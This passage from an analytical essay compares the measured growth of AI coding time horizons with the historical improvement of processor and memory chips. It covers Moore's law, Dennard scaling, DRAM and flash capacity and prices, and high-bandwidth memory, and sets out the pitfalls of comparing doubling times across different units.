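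Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, in units based on the odds of success rather than in human time. When they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the points matched METR's almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be tracking ability in odds, with labels in minutes that fit well in most places but badly between 2 and 30 minutes. If so, this partly supports Lewis, because the logarithm of the horizon seems closer to what the test measures. But Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth. The horizons are calculated without using release dates, so the method doesn't force them to rise steadily over time.

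The scale may also go wrong for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as tracking down one bug, is hard to divide among several people, whereas a project of many months usually consists of smaller pieces of work. She compares such projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. A model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of almost any size, and the horizon could then double many times with little gain in ability. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing up a project well can itself take months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect longer tasks to continue the roughly straight line found so far.

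### Errors in the horizon and errors in its growth

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. This helps explain why the doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis. The horizons themselves changed much more, rising by 28% to 47% when people's failed attempts were counted. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only about four months of progress at the newest rate.

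Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope. ErnestScribbler points out that the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, though he couldn't test this without more data from METR. If so, their times would be too short for an average professional, and the horizon would have grown faster than measured. METR argues that such errors matter little over the long run because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the lengths of the longest tasks were wrong by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the doubling time would change by less than 10%.

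The recent trend is much more sensitive to error because the best horizon doubled only 4.75 times between March 2025 and November 2026. If the measured growth between those dates were off by a factor of two, the true number of doublings would be 3.75 or 5.75, and the doubling time would be 5.3 or 3.5 months. METR acknowledges that a consistent mistake in estimating the length of its longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Even a doubling time of 5.3 months is much shorter than the two years of Moore's law.

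Time horizons also vary by kind of work. According to METR's later summary of *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for mathematics were similar to those for coding, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the coding and computer-use horizons both grew at the newest coding rate, computer use would lag coding by 19 to 24 months, with the same doubling time. The method works less well in some other areas. Nguyen and Fithian note that how long a task takes people was a poor guide to AI success in METR's study of video understanding and in a separate study of a broad range of jobs.

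On real office work, AI's time horizon may differ in its growth rate as well as its length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the two companies. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply. Four months is a short period, and the benchmark horizons are estimates converted from Epoch AI's index. Slower growth on real work is still plausible, because METR says that its tasks are tidier than ordinary work and need less background knowledge. The doubling time of 3.6 months therefore applies to well-defined software tasks with checkable answers, and it could be too short for the rest of a programmer's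 job.

Even on METR's tasks, a constant doubling time only summarizes the period it covers. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to the January data. The curves fitted about equally well and were similar for the past, but their projections differed greatly.

### The join between two sets of tasks

Lewis also offers an explanation for the 2024 acceleration that doesn't require AI progress to have sped up. METR's test combines very short tasks, which make up roughly the easiest quarter, with longer ones. Scores began to rise faster just as the best models passed 25%, which is about where the longer tasks begin.

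The longer tasks may separate models more sharply because they contain many steps. For example, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 36% of 50-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61%. A difference of one point on single steps becomes a difference of about 24 points on the long tasks. If models improved at single steps at a steady rate, their scores would rise slowly over the short tasks and then quickly over the long ones.

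Epoch AI's index began rising faster at about the same time, which *METR Time Horizons* treats as confirmation. Lewis doubts that the two measures are independent. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Both measures may have adopted tests that suited the new reasoning models just as those models arrived. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would look much the same. If he is right, the contrast between the old rate and the new one is partly an artefact of the change in tests. The newest rate is less exposed to this problem, because the models behind it are all well past the point where the tests changed.

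### Applying the same test to chips

The objection that doubling a measure doesn't necessarily double the benefit applies to chips too. Suppose a designer doubles the number of transistors by adding a second, identical processor core. A program that can divide all its work between the two cores runs twice as fast, one that can divide only half its work runs about 1.33 times as fast, and one that can't divide its work runs no faster. The transistor count doesn't show how far growth in computing power turned into practical results, so that has to be measured separately.

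Even for chips, the doubling time depends on the unit. When the number of transistors on a chip of fixed area doubles, each transistor is about 71% as wide as before. So if the count doubles every two years, the width halves every four. The table shows a year of progress in several units, using the newest doubling time for AI and the later form of Moore's law for chips.

| Measure | Change in one year | Doubling or halving time |
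|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Odds of success on a fixed task | 6.5-fold | 4.4 months |
| Raw score on METR's tasks | about 20 points | none |
| Transistors on a chip of fixed area | 1.41-fold | 24 months |
| Width of a transistor | 1.19-fold narrower | 48 months |

AI improved about 5 to 13 times as fast as chips, depending on which of its first two measures is compared with which chip measure. The raw score has no doubling time to compare. Taking logarithms would also remove the doubling time from Moore's law, turning it into a steady rise of half a doubling a year, so this choice of unit isn't a weakness specific to AI. Unlike the chip figures, though, the AI figure also depends on which tasks are chosen and on the people who set the times.

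Price comparisons avoid much of this. They track the price in dollars of reaching a fixed score, so they don't need a ratio scale of ability. The rate of price change still varies widely with the benchmark and the score.

A workable rule is to compare one rate with another and to name both measures. For example, it is sound to say that the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time has been doubling every 3.6 months, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. It is also sound to compare the falling price of a fixed benchmark score with the falling price of a bit. The first rate in each pair can be called faster if the gap is larger than the likely errors and doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. "AI is ten times better than a year ago" breaks the rule, as does "AI is improving seven times as fast as chips" when it leaves out what doubled.

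## The record of processor chips

Moore's law began as an observation about cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wanted to know how many components a chip should have to make each component as cheap as possible. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) describes two opposing effects. A piece of silicon and its package cost about the same whether they hold ten components or thirty, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But more complicated circuits fail more often in manufacture, which raises the cost of each working chip. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

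### Moore's two papers

The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was rising quickly. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, which showed this number doubling every year. At that rate, one transistor in 1959 becomes 64 components in 1965 and 65,536 in 1975, which is where his forecast of 65,000 comes from. He also expected the manufacturing cost of a component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, equivalent to halving every 18 months.

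By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he reported that the number of components on the most complex chips had indeed doubled about every year, and he divided the growth since 1959 among three causes.

| Cause | Growth, 1959 to 1975 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | about 32-fold | 5.0 |
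| Cleverer devices and circuits | about 100-fold | 6.6 |
| All three multiplied | about 65,000-fold | 16 |

Lines had narrowed from about 25 micrometers in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Cleverness, the largest contribution, mostly meant using less of the surface for wiring and for the gaps that insulate components from one another. Moore thought this source of improvement was nearly exhausted, because the components on the memory chip he used as his 1975 data point were already almost as close together as possible. He expected at most another factor of four from better packing.

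The two causes other than cleverness had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. Neither paper gives the 18-month doubling time for the number of components that Altman and many others attribute to Moore's law. Moore denied ever having given that figure, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*.

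### Why a smaller transistor was also a better one

Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon, then etching away the parts that the pattern leaves exposed. The wavelength of the light and the lens limit how fine the pattern can be. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (Rieger, 2019) gives the smallest spacing between parallel lines, measured from the start of one line to the start of the next, as half the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The best machines of 2012 used light of 193 nanometers and an aperture of 1.35, so their lines had to be at least 71 nanometers apart.

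Manufacturers got below that limit by splitting one pattern across several masks and printing them in turn, which adds steps and cost. Machines using extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, entered mass production in 2019 and lowered the limit for a single exposure to about 20 nanometers.

Finer printing makes transistors cheaper because more of them fit on the same silicon. That they also became faster and used less power is due to a set of rules that the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974. Under Dennard scaling, engineers reduce a transistor's voltage in proportion to its dimensions. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

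C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the circuit takes up per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose that all dimensions and the voltage shrink to 0.7 of their old values. The capacitance also falls to 0.7, V² falls to 0.49, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often because there is less charge to move. Multiplying the three gives 0.48, so each transistor uses about half as much power. It also takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and gives off no more heat than before. If a square millimeter of silicon still costs the same, each transistor costs half as much.

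Horowitz, Alon and colleagues point out in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the industry never followed the scaling rules exactly. Rieger finds that chip makers came closest between the early 1990s and the early 2000s. The standard voltage fell from 5 volts before 1990 to just under 1 volt by 2019. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so this fivefold reduction cut the energy of each switching event about 25-fold.

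Leakage ended this. A transistor lets a little current through even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. By the early 2000s the leakage was too large to accept, so voltages almost stopped falling. With V fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor using about as much power as before (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1), so twice as many transistors produce twice as much heat from the same area. Even if the clock speed doesn't rise, the heat grows 1.4-fold.

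In Rieger's data, the heat from high-performance processors peaks at about 100 watts per square centimeter, more than the roughly 70 from the surface of a light bulb's filament. Cooling a chip beyond that point is very difficult. In 2012 a new design, the finFET, turned the transistor's channel on its side so that the gate could control it better. This reduced leakage and allowed one more modest cut in voltage, but it didn't bring back Dennard scaling.

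### From 2,300 transistors to 336 billion

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, went on sale in 1971 with 2,300 transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor*. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion, by Nvidia's count. That is about 90 million times as many, or 26.4 doublings in 53 years, an average of one every 24 months.

But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon, known as dies, joined by a very fast link inside one package. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists 104 billion transistors for each die. Nvidia's newest design, Rubin, which was the company's main announcement in January 2026, also has two dies. Nvidia's description of the architecture from July lists 336 billion transistors in total.

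| End point | Transistors | Doublings since the 4004 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, whole package (2024) | 208 billion | 26.4 | 24.1 months |
| Blackwell, one die | 104 billion | 25.4 | 25.0 months |
| Rubin, whole package (2026) | 336 billion | 27.1 | 24.3 months |
| Rubin, one die | about 168 billion | 26.1 | 25.3 months |

Whether transistors are counted per die or per package hardly matters over half a century, because it changes the total by only one doubling out of 26, but it can change the result substantially over a few years. Tirumala and Wong (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, give 80 billion transistors for Blackwell's predecessor, Hopper, released in 2022. From Hopper to Blackwell, transistors per package doubled every 17 months, while transistors per die grew only 1.3-fold, equivalent to a doubling every 63 months. The two rates are closer when measured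 from Volta, Nvidia's 21-billion-transistor chip of 2017, with a doubling every 25 months per package and every 36 months per die.

The two-die design got around a limit on die size. Lithography machines can expose only a certain area at once, called the reticle limit, and Nvidia's largest dies have been close to it for years. Volta measured 815 square millimeters and Hopper 814. Manufacturers can therefore no longer rely on making a single die larger, the first of Moore's three causes, and now get more area by joining dies together. Moore had suggested in 1965 that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller parts, packaged separately and then connected.

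Rubin allows a cleaner comparison because it has the same number of dies as Blackwell. It has 1.6 times as many transistors after about two years, which implies a doubling time of just under three years. That is slower than Moore's law, though two chips are too few to establish a new trend. The result also depends on counting transistors per package, and there is no obvious reason to stop there. A rack of 72 Rubin chips and their supporting chips has 220 trillion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Counting the rack as one processor would show much faster growth.

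### When the measures came apart

The pace also varied around the two-year average. *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007) reports that new generations of chip technology arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and every two years after that. According to Rieger, the number of transistors per unit of area doubled only about every three years until the mid-1990s, and larger dies made up the difference. Progress was much faster in the late 1990s. The doubling and halving times below are calculated from Rieger's two-year rates for general-purpose processors.

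| Measure | 1995 to 2000 | 2010 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 17 months | 26 months |
| Clock speed | 28 months | fell slightly |
| Speed of a single thread | 20 months | about 49 months |
| Manufacturing cost per transistor (halving) | 20 months | 47 months |

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. In the late 1990s, clock speeds rose 1.8-fold every two years. This was faster than printing smaller features alone would have allowed, because manufacturers were also shortening the transistors' gates especially quickly. Growth slowed in the mid-2000s and then stalled because the heat became unmanageable. Rieger dates the end of the rise to the late 2000s. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) uses clock speed as an example of a poor stand-in for progress, because its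 trend ended while others continued.

Single-thread speed is how fast a processor runs one sequence of instructions. It depends on clock speed and on how much the processor does in each clock cycle, so when clock speed stopped rising, single-thread speed kept improving, but more slowly. Designers found ways for processors to do more per cycle, such as predicting which instruction would come next and starting on it early. This improved performance by about 1.4-fold every two years.

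Such improvements use up a lot of transistors. According to a rule of thumb named after the Intel engineer Fred Pollack, a core's performance grows with the square root of its area, so doubling the area makes the core about 1.4 times as fast. If the number of transistors doubles every two years and designers use all the new ones to enlarge a single core, single-thread speed doubles only every four years, which is close to what Rieger measured. The rule was never meant as a forecast, but it shows how Moore's law could continue while the speed of an ordinary program grew more slowly.

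From the late 2000s, chip makers instead used many of the new transistors to put several cores on each chip. Two cores running at half speed and a lower voltage can do as much work as one fast core while using less power, but only if the program can divide its work between them. Specialized processors divide work even further. Graphics processors, from which Nvidia's AI chips descend, contain thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. For suitable tasks, including neural networks, specialized hardware can do 10 to 100 times as much per watt as a conventional processor. The slowdown in single-thread speed therefore mattered much less for AI than for most software.

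### The cost of a transistor and of a calculation

People disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper, partly because they count different costs. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) puts the fall in the cost of manufacturing a transistor at 20% to 30% a year "while it lasted", which halves the cost every two to three years. Rieger's figures imply a fall of about 34% a year from 1995 to 2000 but only 16% from 2010 to 2017. Transistor density was still growing almost as fast as Moore's law predicts in the later period, but each square millimeter was becoming more expensive. That increase was 15% per two-year generation at first and 30% to 35% after the 22-nanometer generation, when manufacturers needed more masks and processing steps.

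The later figure covers every transistor on the chip, including those that can't be used all the time. Some blocks have to stay switched off or run slowly to avoid overheating, and duplicated cores add area without adding the same amount of performance. If Rieger's highest estimate for these penalties is right, the cost of a useful circuit rose by about 40% every two years. With no penalty, it fell by 30%. The price per transistor rose in the earlier comparison of Nvidia's A100 and H100, but this is weak evidence about manufacturing cost because selling prices also depend on demand and Nvidia's profit margin. Still, all these figures point to slower progress than in the 1990s, and I wouldn't treat a halving every two years as the current rate without new evidence.

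Price indexes also have to account for changes in quality. The US government's producer price index for processors fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 29% a year from 2004 to 2008 and only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, according to *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute*. If the index is right, the time prices took to halve rose from about 13 months to more than eight years, but engineering tests of the chips showed no comparable slowdown in improvement.

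Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) concluded that the index was largely at fault. They reproduced its trend from Intel's posted prices alone by following each model's price over time. That method works when old models get cheaper as better ones arrive. If a company releases a faster chip at the same price without cutting the old chip's price, the method records no change, even though buyers now get more for their money. After adjusting for quality, Byrne and colleagues found that prices fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, a rate that halves prices every 15 months. The official index fell by 6% a year, a rate that would take 11 years to halve them.

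Longer series track the cost of a calculation, regardless of the machine used. In a 2007 history of computing, the economist William Nordhaus found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard of comparison. That is 41 to 46 doublings over about a century and a half, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for the past six decades, doubling every 20 to 21 months. This is slightly faster than the growth in transistor counts and has lasted about as long.

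### AI chips in 2026

Hardware for AI has followed a similar path. Epoch AI estimates that a given level of performance, in a given number format, becomes about 30% cheaper each year, so its price halves every 23 months. The number format matters because AI chips have moved to numbers with fewer and fewer bits. In Tirumala and Wong's figures, each of Blackwell's processing units does twice as many 8-bit calculations per clock cycle as Hopper's. Using less precise 4-bit numbers doubles the rate again, to four times Hopper's 8-bit rate.

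The gain from using fewer bits per number is real for AI, since one of Nvidia's large language models scored 81.1% on MMLU in both the 16-bit and the 4-bit format. But this gain is hard to repeat many times, because a 4-bit number already has only 16 possible values.

A rack with 72 MI455X chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, currently costs $5 million to $5.5 million (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*). Each chip performs up to 40 petaflops, or 40 million billion calculations a second, with 4-bit numbers (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD Unleashes Instinct MI455X GPU, A 320 Billion Transistor Behemoth*). A dollar therefore buys 520 to 580 billion calculations a second at peak, and the price includes the rack's memory, networking and ordinary processors. Comparing this 4-bit figure with an older chip's 16-bit performance would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

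Even two chips measured in the same number format can be hard to compare. SiliconANGLE gives Rubin 50 petaflops and Blackwell 10, a fivefold gain in about two years. Tirumala and Wong give Blackwell 20, apparently because they count multiplications by zero that the chip can skip. With that figure, the gain is 2.5-fold and the doubling time is 18 months instead of 10.

Chip manufacturing is still advancing. Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3-nanometer process and two dies of around 800 square millimeters each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). Rißka reports in *AMD Instinct MI455X vorgestellt* that AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors and combines compute dies made with N2, the 2-nanometer process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, with other dies made with an older 3-nanometer process. These process names no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip,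 so going from "3" to "2" doesn't mean that transistors shrank by a third. Rieger warns that the names have also become an unreliable guide to what a process can do.

### The fastest sustained rate

The fastest rate in this record is for Rieger's combined measure, performance per watt per dollar, which grew between 7.2-fold and 10.3-fold every two years from 1995 to 2000. It doubled every seven to eight months, about the same as METR's original figure for time horizons. However, this measure multiplies gains in speed, power and cost, whereas the time horizon tracks only one gain. Performance per dollar, which leaves out power, doubled every 10 to 13 months. It is fairer to compare this figure with the price of a fixed level of AI ability, which halves every three to five months in the later studies.

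Improvement in the late 1990s was unusually fast, even for chips. Rieger's combined measure doubled about every 16 months before the early 1990s, and every 11 to 19 months from 2010 to 2017. He suggests that the decade or so of Dennard scaling may have been an anomaly. Among single measures, the longest fast run was in the number of components on the most complex chips, which Moore reported in 1975 had doubled every year for 16 years. Most of that run came before the first microprocessor. For processors, the best sustained rate was a doubling of performance per dollar about once a year, which lasted five years in Rieger's figures.

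## The record of memory chips

Improvement in memory is easier to measure than improvement in processors. A bit stored in 1970 did nearly the same job as a bit stored today, so bits per chip and dollars per bit need less adjustment for quality than processor measures do. Two records bear directly on the claim about AI. Flash chips doubled in capacity every year for eight years, and the price of main memory halved about every 19 months for four decades.

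### How a cell stores a bit

A DRAM cell consists of a transistor and a capacitor, which is a pair of conducting surfaces with a thin insulator between them. A charged capacitor stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. To write a bit, the chip turns the transistor on, lets charge flow in or out of the capacitor, and turns the transistor off again. To read the bit, the chip connects the capacitor to a long wire shared by a column of cells. This moves the wire's voltage slightly up or down, and an amplifier at the end detects which. Reading drains the cell, so the amplifier writes the bit back. Charge also leaks out by itself, so the chip typically rewrites every cell about 16 times a second.

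A flash cell is a single transistor with an extra layer, surrounded by insulator, that can hold electrons. A high voltage forces electrons into this layer, where they stay for years without power and make the transistor harder to turn on. The chip reads the cell by applying a moderate voltage and checking whether current flows. It can store several bits in one cell by measuring the charge more finely. Two bits need four distinguishable levels of charge, three need eight and four need sixteen. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels but brings a smaller percentage gain in capacity. Going from one bit to two doubles the capacity, while going from three to four adds only a third.

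Flash can't replace DRAM, because it wears out with repeated writing and is much slower to read. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives read times of 10 to 100 nanoseconds for DRAM and tens of thousands of nanoseconds for a flash card.

Memory chips led the industry's progress for decades because both kinds are mostly one cell repeated in a grid. Shrinking that cell turns almost directly into more capacity, which any program can use, whereas a processor contains many different circuits, and a program may need rewriting before it can use more of them. Manufacturers can also build spare rows and columns into a memory chip to replace faulty ones, so a few defects don't ruin a large chip. This made memory a good product for introducing each new manufacturing process.

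### From one kilobit to 32 gigabits

The first DRAM to sell widely, Intel's 1103 of 1970, held 1 kilobit (1,024 bits) and used three transistors per cell. The 4-kilobit generation followed in about 1973 and soon needed only one, a design that Robert Dennard, of the scaling rules, had patented in 1968. Chips of 16 kilobits came in about 1976, 64 in 1980 and 256 in 1983, then 1 megabit in 1986, 4 in 1989 and 16 in 1992. (These dates can shift by a year or two, depending on whether one counts the first samples or sales in volume.)

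DRAM capacity grew in fourfold steps partly because of how the chip finds a cell. It receives the row number and then the column number through the same pins, so one more pin doubles both the rows and the columns, which quadruples the number of cells. Fourfold growth every three years is a doubling every 18 months, or an annual factor of 1.59. The 18-month figure that people wrongly attribute to Moore therefore describes DRAM's first two decades well.

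| Period | Bits per chip | Doublings | Doubling time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 1992 | 1 kilobit to 16 megabits | 14 | 19 months | 1.55 |
| 1992 to 2014 | 16 megabits to 8 gigabits | 9 | 29 months | 1.33 |
| Since 2014 | 8 to 32 gigabits | 2 | over 60 months | under 1.15 |

The last row follows Ma and Patterson, who expect a fourfold increase in capacity from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 to take more than ten years. Earlier fourfold increases took three to six years. Even when DRAM capacity was growing fastest, it took about five times as long to double as the time horizon of AI coding tools does at the newest rate.

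### What a gigabyte cost

John McCallum, a computer scientist, compiled the best-known series of memory prices from advertisements in magazines and later from online shops. His website has closed, but Ma and Patterson reprint the data. Stanford's *Memory Prices* continues the series with prices from Amazon and warns that it tracks the cheapest listed retail price, not adjusted for inflation, which may differ from what large buyers pay under contract. The rates below are calculated from McCallum's prices. The first price is 70 cents a byte for core memory, which was made of tiny magnetic rings and would soon be replaced by chips.

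| Date | Price per gigabyte | Fall since the row above | Halving time | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about $734 million | | | |
| January 1980 | $6.48 million | 113-fold | 18 months | 38% |
| January 1990 | $106,375 | 61-fold | 20 months | 34% |
| January 2000 | $1,561 | 68-fold | 20 months | 34% |
| January 2010 | $19 | 82-fold | 19 months | 36% |
| November 2022 | $2.15 | 9-fold | 49 months | 16% |

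For forty years, the rate at which prices fell hardly changed from one decade to the next, and then it slowed by more than half. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* reaches much the same result after correcting for inflation. It finds that prices fell by an average of 36% a year from 1957 to 2018, but by only 15% a year from 2010. A second set of prices, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, gives 33% and 12%, though both sets may draw on the same underlying data.

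Between 1990 and 2010 the price of a bit kept halving every 19 or 20 months, although the capacity of a chip was by then doubling only about every 29 months. Manufacturers had other ways to make a bit cheaper, such as fitting the same capacity on a smaller chip and cutting more chips from larger silicon wafers. Measuring only bits per chip therefore underestimates how fast DRAM was improving in those years.

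Memory prices also fell less steadily than the decade averages suggest. From January 1993 to January 1996, the price of a gigabyte fell by only 10%, from $33,063 to $29,875. Over the next 25 months it fell 33-fold, to $906, halving every five months. That is as fast as the slower estimates for the price of a fixed level of AI ability. But much of this drop made up for the three years in which prices barely fell, and over the whole five years the halving time was 12 months. Most studies of AI prices cover only a few years, so researchers could easily mistake a run like this for a lasting rate.

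### What learning contributed

Memory chips became cheaper partly because manufacturers gained experience making them. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly data on individual firms for seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992 to study how a firm's costs changed as it and its rivals made more chips. They estimated that costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, an example of Wright's law. At that rate, a chip would cost about a tenth as much after ten doublings (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107).

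A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more. But a firm with less than a quarter of the market would learn more from all its rivals' production combined than from its own. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

Learning alone can't explain four decades of falling prices. At a 20% learning rate, cumulative output must double 3.1 times to halve the cost, so halving it every 19 months would require output to double about every six months. Cumulative output can easily grow that fast in a product's first year, when the total is still small, but this soon becomes impossible. New generations of chips kept the trend going because each held four times as much data as the last and started a new count of cumulative output. Irwin and Klenow found that little learning carried over from one generation to the next.

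The 20% figure may also be too high. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of quarterly DRAM data, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms making several products at once. These effects were strongest at the start of a product's life.

### Flash and Hwang's law

In 2002 Hwang Chang-gyu, the head of Samsung's semiconductor business, announced that flash chips would double in capacity every year. In *Nanotechnology enables a new memory growth model* (Hwang, 2003), he argued that computers' demand for DRAM would grow slowly, while phones and other consumer devices would need far more storage. Flash could supply that storage because its cells were easy to shrink and could hold several bits each.

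Samsung's chips of NAND, the dense type of flash memory used for storage, followed the rule closely. *Industry's First 60-Nanometer 8-Gigabit NAND Flash Memory* (2004) lists one doubling a year, from 256 megabits in 1999 to 8 gigabits in 2004. *Samsung unveils world's first 16-gigabit NAND flash memory chip* (2005) announced the next doubling a year later. By October 2007 the company had reached 64 gigabits and the rule had held for eight years in a row, according to Kim (2007), in *Samsung Unveils World’s First 64-Gigabit Flash Memory Chip*. The increase from 256 megabits to 64 gigabits is 256-fold, or exactly eight doublings.

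Finer printing accounts for only part of this increase. Between 2004 and 2007 Samsung's quoted line width fell from 60 to 30 nanometers, which makes room for four times as many cells in the same area, but capacity rose eightfold. The other doubling had to come from other changes, such as larger chips or more bits per cell. The dates also make the trend look slightly better than it was, because Samsung was announcing chips it had developed, and customers could buy them only later. Samsung had publicly promised to double capacity every year, which gave it a good reason to have a new chip to announce each autumn.

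The run ended in 2008, when Samsung did not announce a 128-gigabit chip. Chips of that capacity reached the market only around 2012. Manufacturers stopped shrinking the memory cells at around 15 nanometers, because cells that small held few electrons and were so close together that they disturbed their neighbors.

Flash manufacturers restarted growth by stacking cells in layers. Samsung began mass production of stacked flash in 2013, with 24 layers of cells and 128 gigabits on a chip. To make such a chip, a manufacturer deposits a stack of dozens or hundreds of thin films, etches deep, narrow holes through it and lines each hole with a material that traps electrons. A cell forms wherever a hole crosses one of the conducting films. One round of printing and etching therefore produces cells in many layers, so the cost of printing doesn't rise in proportion to the number of cells. The cells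 can also be larger than those in the last flat chips, which makes them more reliable.

In 2025 the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix began producing chips with 321 layers and a capacity of 2 terabits. That is 16 times the capacity of 2013, or four doublings in 12 years, which matches Ma and Patterson's statement that flash capacity continues to double every three years. Stacking restored steady growth, but at a third of the old rate. If Hwang's law had held from 2007 to 2025, a flash chip would have stored about 8,000 times as much as the 2-terabit chip.

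Flash memory during the years of Hwang's law is one of the best precedents for fast improvement in the record of memory chips. It doubled a single, easily counted quantity every 12 months for eight years. METR originally estimated that the time horizon of AI models doubled every seven months, which is 1.7 times as fast as flash. The newest estimate is 3.6 months, or 3.3 times as fast as flash. The long-run AI trend covers a similar number of years, but the newest rate covers a much shorter period.

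### Why DRAM slowed

DRAM couldn't use the same solution because each of its cells needs a capacitor as well as a transistor. The capacitor has to hold enough charge to change the voltage of a long wire by a detectable amount, so it can't shrink in proportion to the rest of the cell. The charge it can hold depends on its surface area, which engineers preserved by making the capacitor a tall, thin cylinder. These cylinders get harder to make with every generation.

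If a cell's footprint halves, the cylinder's width must fall to about 0.7 of what it was. Its surface area is roughly proportional to width times height, so the height must rise 1.4-fold to keep the area constant. Each doubling of density therefore doubles the capacitor's ratio of height to width, and after several doublings it becomes very difficult to etch the hole for the capacitor or to keep it from leaning against its neighbor.

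A better or thinner insulator allows a smaller capacitor, but charge escapes if the insulator is too thin. Charge also leaks through the transistor. Leakage in a processor mainly wastes power, but in DRAM it destroys the data, so a memory transistor must leak far less when switched off. Rewriting the cells more often would help, but it would take more power and time. Finer printing requires the same extra masks and steps that made processors more expensive per square millimeter. A flash manufacturer can spread the cost of one expensive step over hundreds of layers of cells, while a DRAM manufacturer has to recover it from a single layer.

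### What high-bandwidth memory changes

DRAM makers stack up to 16 finished chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), connecting them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. The stack sits right beside an AI processor, and its many short connections carry far more data per second than the wires to an ordinary memory module.

Language models are often limited by memory because they have to read all or many of their weights, the numbers they learned in training, to write each token. Ma and Patterson report that the calculating speed of Nvidia's processors, measured with 64-bit numbers, grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while the rate at which they could fetch data from memory grew only 17-fold. On average, calculating speed doubled every 19 months and the fetching rate every 29 months.

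| | First HBM (2013) | HBM4 (2026) | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per stack | 4 | 16 | 4-fold | 78 months |
| Capacity per die | 1 gigabyte | 4 gigabytes | 4-fold | 78 months |
| Capacity per stack | 4 gigabytes | 64 gigabytes | 16-fold | 39 months |
| Data per second per stack | 128 gigabytes | 2,048 gigabytes | 16-fold | 39 months |

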